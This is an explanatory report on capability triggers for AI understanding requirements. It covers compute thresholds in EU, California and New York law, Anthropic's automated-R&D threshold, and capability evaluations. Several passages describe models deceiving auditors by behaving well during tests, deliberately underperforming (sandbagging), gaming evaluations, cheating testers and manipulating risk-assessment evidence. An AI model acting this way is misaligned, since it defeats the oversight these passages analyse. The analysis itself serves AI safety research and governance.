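# Capability triggers for AI understanding requirements when capability is hard to measure

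## What a capability trigger is and why an understanding requirement needs one

A capability trigger is a rule that moves an AI model into a stricter tier of safety obligations when a measurement of its capability reaches a cut-off. One of those obligations could be an understanding requirement, under which the developer must show, to a stated standard, that it knows how and why its model behaves as it does. That knowledge might come from mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

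Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed this pairing in March 2023. He wanted evaluators to judge developers on how well they understand their models, and he wanted the requirement to become stricter as the models become more capable.

### Hubinger's proposal

Developers and outside auditors were then beginning to test models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for instance, covered an outside test of whether the model could replicate autonomously. Hubinger welcomed such tests but doubted that they could reveal whether a capable model has dangerous aims. A deceptive model can behave well for as long as the test lasts, and each generation of models is better at deceiving auditors. Preventing deception during training need not require outwitting the model, and Hubinger thought it might be easier than catching deception afterwards. He also worried that once passing behavioural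 tests came to count as being safe, developers would have little reason to take on the more difficult work.

Hubinger's alternative is to examine the developer rather than the model. An evaluator would ask the developer what sort of model training produced and why, and would judge the answer. Hubinger expected such a rule to direct a great deal of effort into understanding models. He also expected the public to find it reasonable, since other industries do not normally deploy powerful systems that their makers cannot explain. Behavioural tests would continue alongside the rule.

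He admitted that a central piece was missing, since nobody knew what proof of understanding a model would look like. He reviewed the existing candidates and found each insufficient. One was causal scrubbing, a way of checking a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour. The researcher replaces the parts of the computation that are irrelevant according to the explanation, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If the explanation is simply that the whole model is relevant, there is nothing to replace, so it passes the check even though it explains nothing.

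### Why he trusted tests of capability

The proposal relies on behavioural tests to measure capability, though it rejects them for judging alignment. Hubinger defended this in a follow-up post, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, by distinguishing capability evaluations from alignment evaluations. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, such as replicating autonomously. An alignment evaluation tests when the model would try to do something, for example whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

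An evaluator can make it harder for a model to underperform deliberately by training it on the task before testing it. For example, the evaluator can randomly split a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the other. If the model deliberately picks wrong answers during fine-tuning, the training pushes it towards the right ones. To keep underperforming on the test, it would need an unusual ability to interfere with its own training.

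This step does not help with alignment. A model that hides its aims already acts well in training, so there is nothing for training to correct. And once a model has been trained on a behaviour, we can no longer observe what it would have done by default. Hubinger's trust in capability tests was also limited. He sorted evaluations into four classes by the assumption each one needs, and he expected advanced models to game any test that doesn't involve fine-tuning.

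Hubinger also sketched a deliberately simple example of how the two kinds of test could work together. Before training a larger model, the developer extrapolates from capability tests on the current ones. If the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, training goes ahead. If it might be able to, the developer must first establish that it would not try. Hubinger thought behavioural tests could not establish this, so the developer would have to understand the model. The understanding requirement therefore applies only if the capability tests indicate possible danger. If they wrongly indicate that a dangerous model is harmless, its developer never has to explain it, however rigorous the standard of explanation.

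### The parts of a trigger and the ways it can fail

Whoever writes a trigger has to settle five things:

- the quantity measured, which might be training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model), a score on a capability evaluation, or something broader such as the pace of research;
- the threshold, meaning the value of that quantity at which the stricter tier begins;
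- the moment of measurement, which can fall before training, before release, or at intervals for as long as the model is in use;
- who measures: the developer, an outside evaluator or a public authority;
- the obligation that follows when the trigger fires.

The quantity is nearly always a proxy for whether a model could do serious harm, which nobody can measure directly. A trigger can therefore fail to fire for a model that already has the capability the stricter tier is meant to address (a missed trigger), or fire for a model that lacks it (a false alarm). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cited both problems when it stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, writing that such tests might miss emerging risks or prove overly conservative.

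A missed trigger mostly harms people outside the company, who had no say in the measurement and may not know it took place. The developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, since it loses money and staff time and may have to delay a release, which also makes its customers wait. A developer that does its own measuring therefore has a reason to read doubtful evidence as showing that the trigger hasn't been reached. However, Anthropic argues, of pauses in general, that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the public may end up less safe. On that view, a false alarm can also harm outsiders, at least where the rule binds only some competitors.

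### A real case: Anthropic's automated-R&D threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a trigger whose consequences include interpretability. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its central table matches capability thresholds with the company's own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. One row covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic applies this row to AI research.

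Either of two findings meets the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires aggregate AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at twice the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

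Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If computing power grows threefold over a period and algorithms become three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold. At double the rate, two periods' worth of progress happens in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

This quantity describes a company's research programme over several models, whereas an understanding requirement would apply to a particular model that somebody has to explain. The company also had trouble defining it. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

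Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises that, if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than it has already analysed publicly, it will produce a separate analysis within 30 days of that finding. The threshold covers acceleration that the company will "observe or expect", so the company can act on a forecast.

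Anthropic assesses its own models. Its staff draft the assessment, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. Outside review is mandatory when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that Anthropic has concluded are over this threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model is below the threshold, it therefore has no duty to have anyone else check that conclusion. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic has sought outside review when it wasn't required to.

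The obligation consists of plans for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, better internal attempts to break Anthropic's own safeguards, systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", and risk reports with external review. The alignment assessments are the closest the row comes to an understanding requirement, but they fall short of one because Anthropic does not specify how much of a model's behaviour the interpretability work should explain, how accurate the explanation should be, or what result would count as failing. Its recommendations for the industry go further, calling for a strong argument that models have not acquired dangerous goals, but the company writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

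On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the supporting target, the alignment goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (its public list of safety targets), while it reconsiders which goals work best. It reported that all its recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, now include interpretability evidence, but it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended.

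Three weeks later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's stock-market filings. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest released model that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole programme. But they would make it unclear what an understanding requirement should apply to, since the company has met the threshold but no released model has.

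Whether the trigger fired on time is disputed. In August Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the private version of that assessment and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures imply a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards "not crossed" for 15 July. If they are wrong, the trigger was missed for almost four months.

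Later data do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the same work as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can hardly judge this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

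Version 3.4 still appears to be the latest version of the policy. On 12 November, Zinner said the policy's web page had no dated entry later than August. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of its models.

### Why a late trigger is hard to repair

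Engineers already know how to do much of the work that a trigger usually requires. A company that has built a filter against dangerous requests can turn it on within weeks, and it can impose a delay even faster. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before new frontier models may help improve later ones, and a delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of the next model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

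Understanding does not come on that schedule, because it depends on research that may take years and whose results nobody can guarantee in advance. The lead time of an obligation is the time between the trigger firing and the developer being able to comply. If the trigger for a filter is missed, the exposure ends soon after someone notices the error, but with an understanding requirement it lasts as long as the research takes, unless the developer stops using the model in the meantime. The trigger therefore has to fire well before the capability arrives, and how far before depends on how fast capability grows. Anthropic allows for something like this in its policy, remarking that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding obligations.

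A late start is especially damaging at the automated-R&D threshold. With progress at twice the baseline rate, a two-year research programme that starts on the day the trigger fires would finish after four years' worth of capability growth at the old pace. AI might speed up the interpretability research as well. The Indian Express reports that in METR's informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and Anthropic warns in its own recommendations that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A developer that began late would be relying on models it does not understand to do the research meant to explain them.

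## Training compute as the trigger

Most laws that single out the most advanced AI models use training compute to do so. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so it could trigger an understanding requirement months before the model exists, which would let research on explaining the model start early. But training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and it has become less reliable.

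### How to count it

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters.

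A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is just under the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, which the model would cross with about 1.7 trillion more training tokens.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, peaks at nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would reach the EU threshold in about 29 days.

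The two methods rarely agree exactly. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. If the hardware estimate for the model above were higher by that factor, it would be 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The study recommends taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, here 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is also just over. Errors of this size hardly matter for most models, since regulators space their thresholds by factors of ten, but they do matter if a developer plans its training run to finish just below a threshold.

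### Which operations count

Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run on a large amount of data that gives the model its general abilities. They then improve the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model gets rewards for good answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI would count only pre-training compute. They point out that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to total compute. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, so recounting each version would be impractical.

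The omitted post-training operations are few, but they can have a large effect. Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Post-training's share of compute has also grown. Erben and colleagues report that by 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, which they say they probably would not have expected a year earlier. Heim co-wrote both studies, so the later one partly reflects a change of mind.

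Erben and colleagues therefore start by counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. They also count computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Leaving out the search would shrink the total more than 500-fold. The simple formula omits the search, so it becomes less reliable as developers train more of their models on answers the models generate themselves.

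### The thresholds in law

The table sets out the main legal thresholds. The American order is history, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | A public report at release and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
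| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | For large developers, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests |

None of these laws requires a developer to explain how its model works. The EU duties come closest, because a regulator could treat a developer's failure to understand its model as a failure to assess the model's risks. But the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, and the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

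The EU threshold is a presumption that a provider can contest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. A provider may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

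These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or delay the duties.

The laws differ on what happens when someone trains a model further. A recital of the AI Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training data produced by AI) if this happens before deployment. The European Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the provider has to keep counting. California also counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to an earlier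 model. New York's legislature rewrote its law in 2026 to largely match California's.

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply if the company cannot know or estimate the original compute. For a model with systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

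One third is a high threshold. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took a fifth of the total compute, which is a quarter of the compute used before it. An outside company that used the same share of compute to post-train another developer's model would stay below the threshold, even if it added as much reasoning ability as DeepSeek did. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change makes the company a provider. But the company would have no clear signal that it had new duties, and the original developer's explanation might no longer describe the model in use.

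### The case for compute and its limit

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best measure available for deciding which models regulators should look at. Models trained with more compute predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. Developers would also find it hard to evade a threshold by using less compute, since a smaller run with the same methods produces a weaker model. The expense also means that a compute threshold leaves out small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a 10²⁵ run costs about $7 million and for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million.

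They add that outsiders can check the figure, since a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. But regulators still depend on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of verifying reported compute. Billing records would help now, but they don't cover a developer's own data centres or add up usage across several suppliers. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.

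Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but none of these links is exact. They conclude that a compute threshold should be used to select models for scrutiny, but generally not to decide which safeguards a developer needs. As a principle, they would reserve more burdensome and definitive duties for measures that track risk more closely.

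By that principle, compute alone is too weak a basis for a full understanding requirement. If the rule blocked release until the developer could explain its model, a false alarm might delay a harmless model for years. But compute could justify preparatory duties. A rule could require a developer that expects to exceed the compute threshold to save copies of the model at intervals during training, give interpretability researchers access to them, and publish a plan for explaining the finished model. Heim and Koessler accept precautions of this kind as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Saved copies are especially useful because recreating them after training would be expensive.

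Allowing developers to contest a classification would soften the rule further, but it would reintroduce capability tests. To avoid the requirement, a developer would have to show that its model is weak, and the regulator would have to judge whether the test results reflected the model's full capability.

### Drift from better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models each year without anyone having decided that they are safe. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. An equivalent model could then fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the same capability takes 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, and an equivalent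 model could fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

The true rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at the research institute Epoch AI and their co-authors, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. After two years, performance that had required 10²⁶ FLOP would require 1.25 × 10²⁵ on the central estimate, and between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ across the interval.

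This estimate is of limited use for setting a trigger because it measures how well models predict text, which is weak evidence of any particular dangerous ability. It also covers models only up to 2023, before developers put much compute into training models to reason. A regulator could lower its threshold each year by the estimated rate, but it would be correcting for average progress in text prediction when it needs to know about progress in specific abilities, such as designing pathogens.

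One alternative is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms so that equal values mean roughly equal performance. In principle, this would remove the drift. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now because researchers have not agreed which performance to measure, or at what stage of development. Effective compute based on text prediction is no more closely tied to risk than training compute is, and basing it on capability tests would bring in all the problems of those tests.

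### A stronger model with less compute

Drift makes a threshold too high over time, but compute may also fail to rank models of the same period by capability. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published either figure, so the conclusion rests on inference. Epoch attributed the decrease to OpenAI moving its effort from pre-training to post-training, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

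If Epoch is right, a compute threshold set between the two models would have imposed an understanding requirement on the weaker one and exempted the stronger. The EU's threshold was probably low enough to cover both, so the reversal would not have affected it. The reversal would matter for a standard with several tiers, which has to rank advanced models against one another.

The finding also counts against Heim and Koessler's 2024 expectation that any weakening of the link between training compute and capability would probably be gradual. The link weakened enough to reverse the two models' order within about a year, which is less time than it takes to change a legal threshold. The finding does not refute their claim that post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, because the gap between the two models was probably smaller than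 that. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and counts of training compute don't include this.

### Distillation and other ways under the line

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student can gain abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses to score the student's training material, but not the compute used to train the teacher. They would also exclude the compute used to generate reusable text with the teacher, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data among the things that count.

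The difference can be large. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters scores every token, at two operations per parameter, the scoring adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the student instead trains on the same amount of text that the teacher's developer has already published, its total stays at 6 × 10²² FLOP, more than 30 times lower. Both totals are below the EU threshold, however capable the teacher is.

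How much ability passes to the student is less clear. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which used about 2% as much compute as its original training. They add that small models still seem to lack larger models' flexible reasoning across subjects. But if a narrow skill is enough to cause harm, a small model might acquire it as this one did mathematics.

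New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. California's definition doesn't mention distillation. Such a clause is also useful for an understanding requirement, because an explanation of the original model may not apply to the distilled one, which can learn the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

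Combining models raises a similar difficulty. A developer could join ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one model that switches between them. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component, giving 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the total of 10²⁶. They reason that joining models mostly pools existing abilities. But they admit that a developer could hide compute this way and that regulators may have to change the rule.

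Decentralised training, which spreads a run over computers in many places, doesn't change the number of operations, but it makes the run harder to detect because no single supplier sees all of it. Software that recognises AI training from patterns of power and network use has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but Ansari notes that it does worse when developers divide the work between suppliers, and nobody has tested it systematically against developers trying to evade it. Early public runs of this kind were small. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens across three continents, using 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. An honest developer would report a run above the threshold anyway, so decentralised training mainly helps developers who are already prepared to break the law.

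### Whether moving the threshold helps

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not justified the numbers they chose. Her evidence included cases of a small model outperforming a much larger one from a year or so earlier, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B beating Falcon 180B.

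That comparison is strong evidence against regulating by size but weaker evidence against regulating by compute. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon's training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama's took 7.2 × 10²³, a gap of about five times. Still, a fivefold reduction in compute in so short a time is faster than Epoch's central estimate.

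Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. The American order mainly required reports, and the EU lets providers contest their classification, so neither relied on compute to determine how dangerous a model is. This argument defends those two laws well, but it doesn't support a law that would use compute alone to trigger a demanding requirement. Hooker did not want to discard compute altogether. She proposed thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

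In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the AI policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that reasoning models make compute thresholds go out of date quickly, and that much of the risk comes from a developer's wider activities rather than the properties of a single model. They would regulate the company instead. That would avoid many disputes about counting compute, but an understanding requirement would still need a way to determine which models the company must explain.

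The usual remedy for an outdated threshold is to update it. The AI Act gives the Commission this power, but governments disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given capability needs less compute, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast, with 90% intervals, that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing 10²⁵, and estimated that there were a handful of others.

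Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted it raised, to ease the burden on local companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But a regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it in time. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

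A threshold could also move automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine closely. The rule also fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission therefore expects the level to rise over time.

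A relative threshold fits an understanding requirement less well, because a model does not become easier to explain or less able to do harm when a competitor trains a larger one. Compute for the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would exceed the compute of today's largest run in 17 to 20 months. A developer could then train a new model with as much compute as today's largest and fall outside the tier. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that model would perform like one trained today with about five or six times as much compute.

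## Capability evaluations as the trigger

A capability evaluation tests the model itself, so it can catch a small model that distillation or post-training has made dangerous, which a compute threshold would miss. But the developer needs a working model to test, so an evaluation usually triggers requirements later than a threshold based on planned compute. The result is also harder to interpret, because evaluators have to test the model on tasks that stand in for the real ones and then decide what its score means.

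### From a threat to a tier

Many developers already use triggers of this kind for safeguards such as security and filters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Biological weapons are a good example because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for them.

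The developer first describes how the harm could come about. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, not possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May 2026.

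The developer then defines the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious:

- Anthropic's threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and to deploy them.
- OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
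- The threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also includes radiological and nuclear threats. It covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

None of these definitions contains a number, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind fix a baseline, which stops their thresholds from rising as AI improves. If they compared each model with the chatbots already on the market, a series of small improvements could make novices far more dangerous without any one model crossing the threshold.

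Next, the developer chooses tasks to represent the dangerous ability. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include questions about solving problems in the laboratory. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available tools. For each automated test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the dangerous level. Google DeepMind sets its "alert thresholds" lower, to give warning that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

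Finally, the developer judges what the scores mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. Google DeepMind investigates any model that reaches an alert threshold, but if it finds that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. It admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic does not name the deciding tests in advance.

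So a model can exceed a numerical cut-off at any of these companies without entering a stricter tier. An understanding requirement built the same way would depend as much on the people who interpret the scores as on the tests.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability chooses tasks that are easier than the real threat. Any model capable of the harm should be able to do them, so a model that fails is probably not capable of it, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. An evaluator trying to show that a model has the capability chooses tasks realistic enough for success to show this. A model that fails these tasks may still be dangerous.

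METR used the first kind of reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can run without stopping.

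METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor, partly because OpenAI had made no risky changes to how it built the model. The short time horizon supports that judgement, since a model that fails about half of tasks that long is unlikely to manage a research project lasting months.

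This reasoning stops working once most models pass the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. They give it a test that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2%. If it passes, the chance rises to 37%. If, a few years later, 95% of harmless models also pass, the chance stays at 20% whatever the result.

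Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models now outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Evaluators can replace tests that have become too easy with harder ones, but a dangerous model is more likely to fail harder tasks, so failing them is weaker evidence of safety.

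Models can therefore spend a long time passing every easy test without anyone having shown that they can do the real task. A rule has to specify what happens during that time. It will produce false alarms if passing the easy tests triggers an understanding requirement, but it will miss models that have the capability if it requires success on realistic tasks.

Companies have sometimes acted without being sure whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did so when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the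 model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A report takes far less work than years of research into how a model works, so a developer would probably be less willing to accept a full understanding requirement on the same evidence.

### Why failure does not prove inability

A model that fails even an easy test may still have the ability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. A model that completes a task can certainly do it, but when a model fails, the evaluators may not have found the right way to use it, and they have no principled method of checking whether someone else could get more out of it.

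Their second reason is that a model's score on one set of tasks may not predict its performance on others. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But real attackers don't draw their problems from that set, and may find approaches the evaluators never considered. A model might also have several parts of a dangerous skill and pick up the missing ones from material a user gives it.

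Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also question whether tests can give early warning. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, for example, assume that weaker forms of an ability will appear some time before the dangerous form. The warning would come too late if that gap were shorter than the time between tests, or if the same improvement in training produced both forms at once.

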